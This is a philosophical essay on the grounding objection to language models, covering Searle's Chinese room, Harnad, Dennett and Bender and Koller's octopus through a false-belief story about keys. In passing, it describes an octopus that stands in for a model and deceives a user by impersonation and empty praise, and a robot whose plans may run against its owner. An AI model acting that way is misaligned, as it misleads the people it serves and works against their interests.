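# Derived intentionality and the grounding objection: can a system trained on text represent what others believe?

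## Original and derived content, and what attributing a belief requires

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything, to use an example from Dennett and Haugeland's *Intentionality* (1987). The nineteenth-century philosopher and psychologist Franz Brentano revived the term from medieval philosophy and held that all mental phenomena have this property and no physical phenomena do. The word has little to do with doing something on purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, intentions are one kind of state with intentionality, and beliefs, hopes and fears are others. The content of such a state is what it is about and what it presents as being so. Because of its content, a state can be right or wrong. For example, the belief that the keys are in the drawer is wrong if they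 are in a bag.

Sentences, maps and photographs are about things too, but many philosophers hold that this is only because people make and use them. That view has become an objection to language models, which learn to produce text from very large collections of human writing. The objection is that if a model's sentences mean something only because people mean something by such sentences, then a model that writes about what someone believes has not represented anybody's belief. This is usually called the grounding objection, because researchers use "grounding" for whatever ties a representation to what it represents.

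### Original, derived and as-if intentionality

A thirsty person's desire to drink is about drinking whether or not anybody describes it. Searle (1997), in *The Explanation of Cognition*, calls this intrinsic or original intentionality. The sentence "I am thirsty" is also about thirst and can be true or false, but its intentionality is derived because the string of letters gets its meaning from English speakers. A gardener who says during a drought that the lawn is thirsty is using a metaphor. She means, roughly, that the lawn behaves like an organism that really is thirsty. Searle calls this as-if intentionality and does not count it as intentionality.

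Searle insists that derived content is genuine, and he compares it to the status of artefacts. An object is a knife only because people make, sell and use it as one, but it is literally a knife. A critic who follows him can therefore grant that "Anna thinks the keys are in the drawer", when it appears on a screen, is a meaningful English sentence about a belief, while denying that the model has attributed a belief to Anna. On this view, saying that the model has done so is a figure of speech, like saying that a lawn is thirsty.

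Dennett and Haugeland described something close to a chatbot in 1987. An encyclopedia has derived content. Suppose someone puts its data into a computer and turns its index into a question-answering system. Naive users might think they are talking to another mind, but the system would still be a tool, and its answers would be about things only because of how people use them. They call this a persuasive theme, but not really an argument.

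Their vending machine example shows more exactly how content depends on users. A machine built in the United States enters a certain physical state when someone inserts a quarter. A worthless slug of the right weight sometimes produces the same state, and the owners count that as a mistake. A soft-drink company in Panama then chooses the machine for use there, where the quarter-balboa, struck from the same stock as the American quarter, also triggers that state. In Panama, the quarter-balboa is the right coin and the American quarter counts as a slug. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but its users have different purposes, and these change what the state is about and which of its occurrences are errors.

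Dennett thinks that people are in the same position as the machine, only more sophisticated. A shopping list on paper has derived content. If the shopper memorises the items instead, he argues, whatever stores them in her brain has exactly the same status as the ink. If he is right, critics cannot fault language models for lacking a kind of content that people have, because nobody has it. They can only say that human states are richer or better connected to the world, which is a difference of degree. Not all defenders of language models rely on this argument. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) keep the critics' contrast and ask whether a model's states have "intrinsic meaning", meaning that does not depend on an outside interpreter.

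### The keys story

Anna leaves her keys in a drawer and goes out. While she is away, Ben moves them to a bag. Anna comes back. Someone gives a language model this story, followed by the words "Anna thinks the keys are in the", and the model continues with "drawer".

The continuation is correct although the keys are in the bag. To attribute a belief is to represent an agent as taking something to be so, whether or not it is so, which here requires distinguishing where the keys are from where Anna thinks they are. The attribution itself can also be wrong. If Anna watched Ben through the window, a neighbour who supposes that she still expects to find the keys in the drawer is mistaken about Anna, even if he knows where the keys are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "higher-order intentionality" for beliefs about beliefs. Psychologists call the capacity for them "theory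 of mind", after a 1978 paper in which David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have one.

A model might produce "drawer" for a poor reason, such as a bias toward the first place mentioned. Experimenters can catch such shortcuts by varying the story, for instance by letting Anna watch the move. If the grounding objection is sound, however, even a model that handled every variant correctly would produce strings that become attributions of belief only when someone reads them.

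### The argument

Set out in steps, the objection runs as follows. A text-only model is a language model whose training data consist of text alone.

1. Attributing a belief requires a state with content: a state that is about an agent and about what the agent takes to be so.
2. The states of a text-only model have no content except the content that human interpreters give them.
3. Therefore a text-only model attributes no beliefs to anyone.

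The conclusion follows only if attributing a belief requires content that the attributor has without anyone's interpretation. A diary may contain the sentence "Anna thinks the keys are in the drawer", which has derived content, but nobody thinks the diary itself attributes a belief to Anna. With "content" understood in this stricter sense, the argument is valid, and most of the dispute is about the claim that a text-only model's states have no content of their own. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the 1980 article that introduced the Chinese room, Searle argued that running a program is never by itself enough for intentionality. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller supported a similar conclusion about learning from text with the story of an octopus that taps a telegraph cable.

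Showing that a model's states have content of their own would remove a premise of the grounding objection, but the objection's conclusion could still be true. The model might have one state about keys and another about drawers, but none about what Anna believes. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model's internal states and outputs can have meaning of their own. They leave aside whether models understand language or have mental properties, and they think grounded states are unlikely to be sufficient for either.

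### What is borrowed, and in what sense

Critics sometimes object that a model's meanings are borrowed. The objection can be about the sentence the model outputs, the internal states behind it, or the concept of belief, and answering one version does not necessarily answer the others.

The objection is weakest when applied to the output sentence. "Drawer" means what it does because of how English speakers use the word, and neither the model nor Ben had any part in that. If Ben tells a friend "Anna thinks the keys are in the drawer", his sentence is also a string of sounds that gets its meaning from the minds of speakers. Any difference between the two must lie in how the sentence was produced. A photocopy of Ben's note only reproduces what Ben wrote. A language model, as Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, mostly produces sentences that are not copies of anything a person wrote, so their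 meaning is not simply that of some earlier author.

The model produces its sentence by computing vectors, which are long lists of numbers, for each piece of the text. If some of these vectors were about the keys, and about Anna's view of the keys, without anybody reading them that way, the sentence would get its meaning from them, much as Ben's gets its meaning from what he believes. A user could then misunderstand the model the way people misunderstand each other. Searle would reject the premise. He argues that the electrical changes in a pocket calculator count as addition only because people interpret them as addition, and that the same is true of every commercial computer. Similarly, a knowledgeable person can infer a tree's age from its rings, although the wood expresses nothing. By that reasoning, a researcher who found a vector that varied reliably with Anna's belief would have found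 something researchers could interpret, but not yet a state that is about Anna.

A system's concept of belief could be derived even if its other concepts were original. A system might have states that are about keys, drawers and bags in their own right, and might also have learned which sentences with "thinks" people tend to write after which stories. The idea that someone can be mistaken about the world would then belong to the writers, and the system would reproduce traces of it. This version of the objection bears most directly on the keys story. Stock examples in the literature on grounding are dogs, coconuts and uranium, and a convincing account of how a model's states come to be about those things would not answer it.

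"Borrowed" also has two senses, which are easy to confuse. Content can be borrowed because it depends on an interpreter now, or because a thinker acquired it from others who already had it. On the view that Dennett and Haugeland describe, the ink marks "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" are about Napoleon because of the sentence's role in a language that people use to talk about him. A student who learned about Elba from a textbook got her belief from its author, but the belief is hers, and it is still about Napoleon after she has lost the book. Knowledge from testimony is borrowed only in this second sense. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of enriched uranium, which most people have never been near but can still think about.

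Whether content is original or derived depends on who sustains it now, not on how it was acquired. Learning everything from human writing therefore doesn't by itself make a model's content derived, just as learning from teachers doesn't prevent a pupil from having beliefs of her own.

Coelho Mollo and Millière describe language models as an additional link in the chain of testimony, in much the same position as most people with regard to uranium. A critic can reject the comparison, because a printing press also transmits knowledge and has no thoughts about uranium. Something must distinguish a person who learns about uranium from a press that prints facts about it. The two philosophers agree that a causal connection to the world through human authors is only part of what a model needs. Its states must also have the function of carrying information about the world, so that they can succeed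 or fail at it. They call this second requirement much more challenging to meet.

People normally have only indirect access to each other's beliefs. A human reader of the keys story cannot see Anna's belief and has the same evidence as the model, a few lines of text. If the reader attributes a belief to Anna and the model does not, the difference comes from what each brings to those lines. The reader has held beliefs, has found some of them false, and has watched people look for things in the wrong place. Whether text can replace that experience is a harder question than whether it can teach someone about uranium, because the uranium case assumes a learner who already has thoughts.

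### Five notions of grounding

Researchers use the word "grounding" for several relations, and Coelho Mollo and Millière separate five of them. Keys can illustrate each one:

- **Referential grounding** connects a representation to the thing in the world that it is about, as Anna's phrase "my keys" connects to the metal objects in Ben's bag.
- **Sensorimotor grounding** connects a word to sensory or motor representations in the same system, such as "key" to the feel of metal and the turn of a wrist.
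- **Relational grounding** connects a word to other words, such as "key" to "lock" and "open".
- **Communicative grounding** is the work by which speakers settle on a shared meaning, as when Ben asks Anna "House keys or car keys?" before he answers her.
- **Epistemic grounding** connects a word to stored information, as a hotel's database connects "key 12" to a room.

The objection depends on referential grounding. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who formulated the "symbol grounding problem" in 1990, illustrated it with someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Every entry leads only to other entries, and relational grounding just adds more connections within the dictionary. Harnad proposed grounding symbols in perception and action, but Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that this links one representation to another, and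 that the connection between a mental image of a key and actual keys needs explaining as much as the connection between the word and keys does. Speakers who negotiate a shared meaning also rely on representations that already have content, and the entries in a database must get their content from somewhere too. Coelho Mollo and Millière make an exception for logical words such as "and", whose whole meaning may lie in the inferences they permit, so a model could learn all of it from text.

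The demand for referential grounding is harder to apply to the keys story than to a sentence about dogs, because Anna and Ben are invented and nothing can connect the name "Anna" to a woman who does not exist. The same problem arises for human beliefs. Dennett and Haugeland count the fact that children can have beliefs about Santa Claus among the general puzzles of intentionality. The critic must either apply the demand to the general terms in the story ("keys", "drawer", "thinks") or retell the story about real people.

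"Thinks" is hard to classify in a different way, because it is neither a logical connective nor a word for something one can point at. If beliefs are real states of people, a representation of belief presumably needs some connection to those states, perhaps through the speech and behaviour they cause. But part of the word's meaning surely lies in inferences, such as the step from "Anna did not see Ben move the keys" to "Anna thinks the keys are where she left them". The larger that part is, the more of the concept text could supply, and the exception for "and" may be broader than Coelho Mollo and Millière suppose.

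### Training, and the reach of the objection in 2026

How far the objection applies to a given system depends on its training, which typically has two phases. In pre-training, developers feed the model sequences from a very large corpus, cut into tokens. A token is a word or a piece of one. Millière and Buckner (2024) report in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that GPT-4's software splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually follows more probable in that context. If the corpus contains enough stories like Anna's, the model will become more likely to predict "drawer". In post-training, developers tune the model further on pairs of instructions and good responses, on human judgements about which of two responses is better,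 or on rewards for success at a task. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that tuning on preferences for factual accuracy can give internal states a function that concerns the world.

The grounding objection applies most clearly to a model pre-trained on text and given no other training. Similar models are still in use. In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) of its gpt-oss models, which it had trained on text alone and then tuned with rewards. Outsiders have trouble telling whether many newer systems learned from text alone, because only published training data can confirm it. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, separates open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from open-source models, whose developers also publish the training data and code. The safest examples are therefore open-source models such as EleutherAI's Pythia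 and Ai2's OLMo, which are not among the leading systems. Lambert classes better-known series such as Kimi and GLM as open-weight.

Parameter and token counts don't show what kind of data a model was trained on. Mistral Large 4, whose weights the French company Mistral released in October 2026, has a trillion parameters, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Reflection AI announced Beam the same month, and Under30CEO's *Open Weight Models Get a Big Test With Reflection's Beam* (2026) gives the company's own figure of 23.8 trillion training tokens, but a token can stand for part of an image as well as part of a word.

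Today's leading commercial models, such as the current GPT, Claude and Gemini models, accept images as well as text, as did a version of GPT-4 that Millière and Buckner described. Their developers also train them with rewards and train them to use tools such as search engines and code interpreters. This training can be extensive. Reflection reports that Beam generated over 100 million rollouts, which are complete attempts at a task that the training procedure can then score.

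The argument concerns text-only models, so it does not strictly apply to such systems. A critic can extend it by claiming that the additions bring no content of their own, and this extension is fairly strong for images. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that multimodal training, on images or sound as well as text, is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. People take the photographs in the corpus, and linking the vector for a picture to the vector for a word still links one representation to another. They concede that a picture resembles its subject more fully than a description does. That resemblance helps more with keys and drawers than with beliefs, because a photograph of the open bag shows where the keys are, but the viewer still has to work out what Anna believes.

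Rewards and tools are harder to dismiss. When a model is trained on whether its programs run or crash, the internal states that training strengthens depend on something other than the statistics of a corpus. What those states would be about depends on the task. Rewarding a model for code that passes its tests puts little pressure on it to represent anyone's beliefs, but rewarding it for predicting where a misinformed person will look for her keys might put more.

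## Searle's Chinese room

By the late 1970s some AI researchers claimed that computers already understood natural language to some degree, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. Searle wrote his 1980 paper against that claim. His main example was the work of Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, whose program answered questions about short stories.

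In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant. It arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. Readers asked whether he ate the hamburger will answer no, even though this isn't stated. In another story, the man is very pleased with his hamburger and gives the waitress a large tip, and readers will answer yes. Schank's program could give the same answers because it had a "script", a stock of general information about restaurants, which it used to fill in unstated details.

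The keys story sets a similar task. It never states where Anna thinks the keys are, so a reader has to work that out from what people generally do and know. But whether the man ate is a fact about what happened, and a script of the usual course of events is enough to supply it. The right answer about Anna is the place where she left the keys, even though they are now in the bag. A program that tracked only where things end up would answer incorrectly. A programmer in Schank's style could fix this by adding a rule: if a person leaves a thing somewhere and is away when someone moves it, answer questions about where they think it is with the place where they left it.

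Searle uses "strong AI" for the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands such stories, and that its program explains how people understand them. He does not object to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind, and he notes that Schank need not hold the strong view.

### Inside the room

Searle suggests testing a theory of the mind by asking what it would be like if one's own mind worked as the theory says. He imagines himself in a locked room. He knows no Chinese and isn't sure he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for correlating its symbols with those in the first. A third batch comes with more English rules, which tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back. The rules identify symbols only by their shapes, which is what "formal" means in this argument.

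The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the English rules a program, and they call the symbols he hands back answers to the questions, but he doesn't know any of this. Eventually the rules become so good, and he becomes so practised at following them, that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's.

He also receives stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. Suppose the keys story arrives in both languages. He reads the English version, works out what Anna missed and writes "drawer". Later he matches shapes and hands out the Chinese characters for "drawer". The two answers look equally good from outside, but he has no idea that he has answered the same question twice.

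Searle concludes that he understands nothing of the Chinese stories, although he has everything that a program could give a computer. A computer therefore understands nothing of them merely by running the same program. Searle says that he understands French stories less well than English ones, and German stories less well still, but that he and the computer have no understanding of the Chinese stories at all.

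### The premises

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, reduced the argument to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Computer programs are formal.
2. Human minds have contents.
3. Form by itself neither constitutes content nor suffices for it.
4. Therefore programs neither constitute minds nor suffice for them.

The first premise is about what a program is. In Alan Turing's early theory of computers, a rule might tell the machine to print a 0, move one square to the left and erase a 1. The rule works the same way whatever the user takes the 0s and 1s to stand for. Searle supports the second premise by pointing out that when he thinks about an election, the words that go through his mind are about the election because he attaches meanings to them.

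Searle uses the thought experiment to support the third premise. He also says that this premise is, at one level, true by definition, but that isn't enough for his argument. If "form" simply means elements that have no content of their own, the premise is trivial, and Searle must instead use the thought experiment to persuade people that a running computer contains only form in that sense.

Even if all three premises are true, they show only that running a program does not guarantee content. Searle accepts that brains can be described as running programs, and he regards it as an open question whether something made of silicon could think. The grounding objection depends on the stronger claim that a text-only model's states have no content of their own. Searle tries to reach that claim by arguing that a computer's other properties are irrelevant, because the same program could run on water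 pipes, or on a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. But a machine can have properties that its program lacks. A language model, for example, has a training history and causal relations to things outside it. Someone who thinks that content depends on such properties can accept everything Searle concludes about programs and still credit the model with content.

### The systems reply

At Berkeley, Searle met the objection that the whole system understands Chinese, rather than the man, who is only one part of it. The system also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols.

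Searle responds by having the man memorise the rules and the symbols, do the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system is now inside him. He still doesn't understand Chinese, so Searle argues that the system doesn't either, because it is just a part of him. A defender may say that the man now contains two subsystems, one for each language. Searle replies that they are not remotely alike, because the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another.

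The man's failure to understand Chinese is weak evidence that no system inside him understands it. Parts of a person's visual system judge distance by comparing the images from the two eyes, even though the person doesn't know how those images differ. Searle relies on what the man would report, but that depends on the language of the question. The man says no when asked in English whether he understands Chinese, but when asked in Chinese, he follows the memorised rules and produces the characters for "yes". The "yes" doesn't show that anything in him understands Chinese, because the dispute is over whether such output means anything. The "no" is good evidence about the English speaker but poor evidence about anything else in his head. Searle is right that his opponents have given no independent reason to believe in a second understander, but he has not ruled one out.

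Searle also objects that the systems reply would attribute minds to too many things. At some level of description a stomach takes in information, transforms it and produces an output, so by the same reasoning a stomach would understand things too. One possible answer is that the symbols in the room can be systematically read as sensible replies to questions about stories, and digestion has no such reading. Searle anticipates this and says that the Chinese symbols carry information only for the people who interpret them. The two sides still disagree about whether the fit between the symbols and their subject matter belongs to the system or only to its readers.

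### The robot reply

A group at Yale proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that its program would control something very much like perceiving and acting. Searle points out that this gives up strong AI, because it adds causal relations with the world to the program. He then argues that the addition doesn't help, by imagining the man in the robot in place of the computer. Some of the Chinese symbols the man receives come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the robot's limbs, but he doesn't know this.

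If this robot were in the hallway while Ben moved the keys, and someone asked it where Anna would look, its arm would point at the drawer. The man inside would have matched some shapes and handed out others without knowing about the keys, the camera or the arm. Searle says that the robot has no intentional states and moves about only because of its wiring and program.

The example shows that the man in the robot doesn't know what the symbols are about, but the robot reply doesn't require him to know. Its defenders hold that a state is about keys because of how it is connected to keys, and a nerve cell in Anna's visual system knows no more about keys than the man does. To refute them, Searle would have to show that a symbol can be about something only if whoever handles it knows what that is, but he assumes this in his example.

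Searle agrees that if such a robot's behaviour matched a person's over a large range, we would find it irresistible to suppose that it had intentionality, but only until we learned that a formal program accounted for what it did. He says we keep attributing intentionality to dogs and apes partly because they are made of similar stuff to ourselves. This similarity is a reason for more confidence about dogs, but it doesn't show that knowing how something works should count against its having a mind. A complete neuroscience might explain every movement of Anna's hand toward the drawer without reference to keys, and nobody would conclude that she had no beliefs about them.

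### The Churchlands' luminous room

Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, agree with Searle that the room does not understand Chinese, but argue that he isn't entitled to his third premise, that form can never suffice for content. The research programme of classical AI rested on the hypothesis that symbol manipulation with the right structure and the right connections to inputs and outputs produces cognitive states. Searle's premise assumes that this hypothesis is false. The Churchlands estimate that the premise already carries 90 percent of the weight of the conclusion.

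They illustrate this with a parallel argument, set just after James Clerk Maxwell suggested in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A critic reasons that electricity and magnetism are forces, that the essential property of light is luminance, and that forces by themselves neither constitute luminance nor suffice for it. The critic concludes that electricity and magnetism cannot be enough for light. As proof, the critic asks us to imagine a man in a dark room who pumps a bar magnet up and down. According to Maxwell, the magnet sends out electromagnetic waves, yet the room stays dark.

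The critic is wrong, because the man's hand does produce waves of the same kind as light. It moves too slowly, by a factor of about 10<sup>15</sup>, for a human eye to detect them. Churchland and Churchland think the Chinese room may look "semantically dark" in a similar way, and that Searle's argument exploits how little anyone understands about meaning.

Searle addresses the analogy in his companion article in the same issue of *Scientific American*. He argues that electromagnetic radiation is a physical phenomenon with causal powers, some of which might be unknown at a given time. Symbols as such have no physical properties, because any material can embody them, so syntax has no hidden powers for scientists to discover. He adds that the Churchlands have mistaken his target. He defines strong AI as the view that anything running the right program *must* think, and he has never denied that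 some computers might think.

Searle is right about symbols in the abstract. But a computer running a program is a physical object, and its voltages act on one another in a pattern that the program describes. That pattern might matter to content even though the material does not. The Churchlands' comparison gives good reason to distrust the man's impression that nothing in the room means anything, but no positive reason to think that something does. Maxwell had a theory of how the waves in the dark room differed from visible light, and physicists could test it. There is no agreed theory of content from which to work out what to measure in the Chinese room.

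### Rules that nobody wrote

In the original story, programmers write the rule book, but the developers of a language model write no rules about restaurants or keys, because training sets the model's parameters. Searle's argument can easily be adapted to this. Instead of the rule book, the man would have tables of numbers and instructions in arithmetic. For each piece of Chinese text, he would look up a list of numbers, then multiply and add to get a probability for every possible next token. He could also carry out the training by covering the next character in a Chinese book, calculating a prediction, uncovering the character and following a rule for adjusting the tables. However many books he worked through, he would still not know what any character meant.

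Searle made a similar argument against the neural networks of 1990. He replaced the room with a "Chinese gym" full of people who speak only English, each doing the work of a node or a connection. None of them understands Chinese, and one person working through the steps in order could compute whatever they compute together. The Churchlands had suggested that a large enough gym might have mental features that no individual in it has, as a brain does. Searle accepted that this was possible, but denied that computation would have anything to do with it. He had already claimed in his 1980 paper that a system could match a native speaker without understanding Chinese "regardless of how it was programmed".

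So if the original argument works, it also works for learned rules, but one's imagination about the case becomes harder to trust. If a model used each of its trillion parameters once per token, and the man did one multiplication a second, he would need more than thirty thousand years to produce "drawer". According to Churchland and Churchland, Searle insists that speed is irrelevant, since a slow thinker is still a thinker. Even if so, the man's sense of what is going on would cover only a tiny fraction of the process.

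Learning makes more of a difference to where the apparent content comes from. Searle says that whatever intentionality computers seem to have is in the minds of the people who program and use them. This fits Schank's program, because its programmers chose the symbol that would stand for a hamburger. Nobody chose a vector in a language model to stand for keys, or for Anna's view of where they are. Researchers have to find such vectors, if they exist, and can misidentify them. Searle can still say that the vectors have only the content people read into them, but he can't trace that content to a programmer's choice, which gave the idea of derived content much of its plausibility in the case of Schank's program.

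### Harnad and the missing connection

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad treats the Chinese room as one example of a more general difficulty. He defines a symbol system as a set of arbitrary tokens and explicit rules for combining them by shape. The system as a whole must also have a systematic interpretation. The symbol grounding problem is to explain how that interpretation could belong to the system itself rather than being "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

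Harnad's example of learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary comes in two versions. In the first, an adult who already speaks another language would find the task very difficult, but perhaps not hopeless. Cryptologists have deciphered ancient languages from texts alone, which Harnad attributes to their knowledge of a first language and their experience of the world. In the second, someone has to learn Chinese as a *first* language with only the same dictionary. Harnad thinks this is impossible, and that a purely symbolic model of the mind is in the same position.

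The man in the room is like Harnad's cryptologist because he already speaks English and has eaten in restaurants. If he compared enough stories, he might begin to guess which squiggle meant "hamburger". A text-only model is closer to the first-language learner. It isn't exactly what Harnad was criticizing, since he denied that neural networks are symbol systems in his sense, but its training data, like the dictionary, contain only more words.

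As a remedy, Harnad proposes that a system should form "iconic" representations, which are copies of what reaches its senses, and then learn "categorical" ones, which keep only the features that distinguish one kind of thing from others. Neural networks could do this learning. A system that has learned to pick out horses and stripes in this way can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes", and could recognise a zebra the first time it saw one.

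Searle argues that no program is enough for content. Harnad agrees but goes further, arguing that the symbols lack a connection to the world through the senses. Searle does not accept that such a connection would supply what is missing. In his answer to the robot reply, he argues that a camera just sends the man more symbols. Harnad also thinks it is a mistake to attach a camera to a self-contained symbol system. In his design, sensory representations constrain how the system handles its symbols, so there is no separate symbol-shuffling stage for the man to take over. Searle's robot example therefore does not straightforwardly refute him. However, Harnad says that passing his tests would not guarantee that a system had captured subjective meaning.

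A critic of language models has to choose between the two positions, because Searle's argument implies that a model with a camera would understand no more than one without. A critic who recommends cameras and robot bodies as a remedy therefore disagrees with Searle.

Harnad's remedy is also much easier to apply to keys than to beliefs. Anna looks the same whether she thinks the keys are in the drawer or in the bag. Her belief may show when she reaches for them, but where she reaches also depends on what she wants. If she wanted to hide them from Ben, she might avoid the drawer because she thought they were there. A detector for horses can look for the features that horses share, but no movement is common to everyone who believes that the keys are in the drawer. "Thinks" might still inherit its grounding from other words, as "zebra" does, but it is hard to say which ones.

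### Dennett and natural selection

Dennett rejects Searle's contrast between computers and people. His argument starts from the vending machine that was moved from the United States to Panama. In its first sale there, the machine accepts a quarter-balboa just as it used to accept quarters, and the question is whether it has made a mistake.

Dennett's answer depends on why the machine is there. If the local franchise holder chose it for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, that is now its function, and it has identified its first coin correctly. If it reached Panama through a shipping error, its response to the first coin means nothing. Its later responses will mean something once somebody notices that it is useful and starts using it to detect quarter-balboas.

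Dennett then describes a far more capable artefact. Someone who wants to live in the twenty-fifth century goes into hibernation and leaves a robot to protect her until 2401. The robot has to find energy, anticipate dangers, bargain with rival robots and make its own plans, some of which may go against her interests. Believers in original intentionality must say that all its content is derived, because she built it for her purposes. If so, he argues, people's content is derived too, because on Richard Dawkins's account of evolution, natural selection shaped their bodies and brains as survival machines for their genes.

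In this argument, natural selection takes the place of the franchise holder. It favoured hearts because they pump blood and frogs' visual systems because they help frogs catch flies. If a frog snaps at a lead pellet, the snap counts as an error because the visual system is for helping the frog catch flies.

One reply is that natural selection is not an interpreter. Unlike the franchise holder, who has a purpose and could tell us what it is, natural selection has no purposes or foresight and represents nothing, as Dennett himself emphasises. No mind has to interpret Anna's memory of the drawer for it to be about the drawer. Evolution may explain how she came to have states with content, but this makes them "derived" only in the way a pupil's knowledge derives from her teacher. The comparison with the vending machine therefore fails, because people's mental states don't depend on an interpreter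 for their content, as shopping lists do.

Dennett has a further argument that this reply does not answer. The function of the frog's mechanism may be to detect flies or to detect small dark moving things. If both descriptions fit its history equally well, he thinks there is no deeper fact about which one gives the content of the frog's state. The same would then hold for human thoughts. Their content would be less exact than Searle supposes, but that wouldn't make it depend on an interpreter.

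The reply also requires Searle to explain why, if a process without a mind gave human states content that nobody reads into them, no such process could do the same for a machine. He answers that intentionality is a biological phenomenon, like lactation or photosynthesis, and that a computer simulation of photosynthesis makes no sugar. The comparison works only if content is more like sugar than like a calculation, which gives the same result on any machine that carries it out.

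### Beliefs in the room

If Searle's argument is sound, a program has no content merely by virtue of being a program. Searle says that a computer that types "4" when asked for 2 plus 2 has no idea that "4" means 4. The same would apply to its outputs about hamburgers, keys and Anna's beliefs. Tests of whether models can follow false beliefs would therefore have no bearing on whether a program attributes such beliefs to anyone.

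For the same reason, the argument doesn't support critics who think beliefs are harder to learn about from text than keys are. The thought experiment isn't set up to test that idea, because the man in the room already has the concept of belief. He uses it whenever he reads an English story, and lacks only a connection between that concept and the Chinese symbols. The worry about a text-only model is that it may have no such concept to connect. Investigating that worry requires imagining a learner who starts without the concept. Harnad's first-language learner, who has only a dictionary to go on, is a better model of such a learner than the man in the room.

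## Bender and Koller's octopus, and the reply that text reveals its authors' beliefs

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning, even in principle. The two computational linguists were responding to publications that credited models such as BERT and GPT-2 with understanding language. They imagine an octopus on the sea floor that has never seen a person and has only people's messages to learn from, so it seems to start with much less than the man in Searle's room.

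### Meaning as a link to intentions

"Form" is whatever one can observe of language, such as ink on a page or the bytes of a text file. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between forms and something that is not language. Let E be the set of expressions in a language and I the set of communicative intents, where a communicative intent is what a speaker is trying to get across. Meaning is then the relation

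M ⊆ E × I

which is a set of pairs (e, i). Each pair joins an expression to an intent that someone can use it to convey. To understand an utterance is to recover the intent i from the expression e.

The same words can serve different intents, so Bender and Koller add a second relation,

C ⊆ E × S

which pairs each expression with its conventional meaning s, the part that stays the same from one use to the next. A speaker picks an expression whose conventional meaning suits her intent in the circumstances, and the listener works backwards. His knowledge of the language takes him from e to s. To get from s to i, he needs what he knows about the situation and some hypotheses about the speaker's state of mind.

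Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, give the example of a speaker who asks "Can you open the window?" when the window's handle is broken. If she doesn't know about the handle, she is asking the listener to open the window, and he should tell her that he can't. If both of them know about it, and each knows that the other knows, she probably wants to find out whether the window will open anyway. The conventional meaning is the same in both cases, but her intent depends on what she believes. A listener who couldn't represent her beliefs therefore couldn't reliably recover her intent.

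Bender and Koller's definition makes attributing beliefs part of understanding language, so their objection applies directly to the keys story. A model that completes the story with "drawer" has understood it only if it has recovered what the storyteller is trying to convey about Anna. This holds even though Anna is invented, because Bender and Koller allow for intents about imaginary worlds. Their opponents can also use the definition, since a text-only model that formed hypotheses about speakers' states of mind would have part of what Bender and Koller think it must lack.

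### Three messages to the octopus

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and write to each other over an undersea telegraph cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. He knows no English and can't see the islands, but he is very good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies accurately. One day he feels lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

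As long as A only wants to chat, O does well, because he has observed many such exchanges. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed instructions for building one, and asks what B thinks. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so he can't try the design. But he has noticed that B tends to praise A's projects when she uses similar words, so he sends some praise. A may be satisfied with this, but Bender and Koller say that she alone is then giving the reply its meaning.

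Finally, an angry bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and asks how to defend herself with them. A helpful answer, unlike praise, would have to connect words with the things around her and solve a problem that never came up in the earlier messages. Bender and Koller think A would then discover O's deception, if she survived.

The story gives the octopus, O, mental capacities that a language model does not obviously have. He is lonely, and he sets out to pass himself off as B. To plan that deception, he has to represent A as falsely believing that B is writing to her. So O already knows what it is to be mistaken, as the man in the Chinese room does, even though O doesn't know what "coconut" means. The intuition that O doesn't understand "coconut" therefore leaves open whether a learner without the concept of belief could get it from the messages on the cable.

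### Programs and photographs

Bender and Koller add two cases that don't depend on an imaginary animal. In one, developers train a language model on a huge number of Java programs, with no information about what the programs do when they run, then ask it to execute a program and report the output. In the other, the training data are English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two. A tester shows the model a photograph and asks how many of the dogs in it are jumping. Or the tester reports that Kim saw the picture and said "What a cute dog!", and asks what is cute. The right answer is a region of the photograph.

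Bender and Koller admit that these tests are ridiculous and seem unfair to the model, but they say that this is the point. Somebody who knows Java can work out what a program will do, and somebody who knows English can answer questions about a picture, so the tests must be impossible for the model because its training data left something out.

Kim's remark is the closest example to the keys story, because the tester asks what somebody meant. A text-only model could correctly answer that Kim was admiring the dog, but it couldn't pick out the dog in the picture. The case therefore tests referential grounding well but is a poor way to find out whether the model has recovered anything about Kim.

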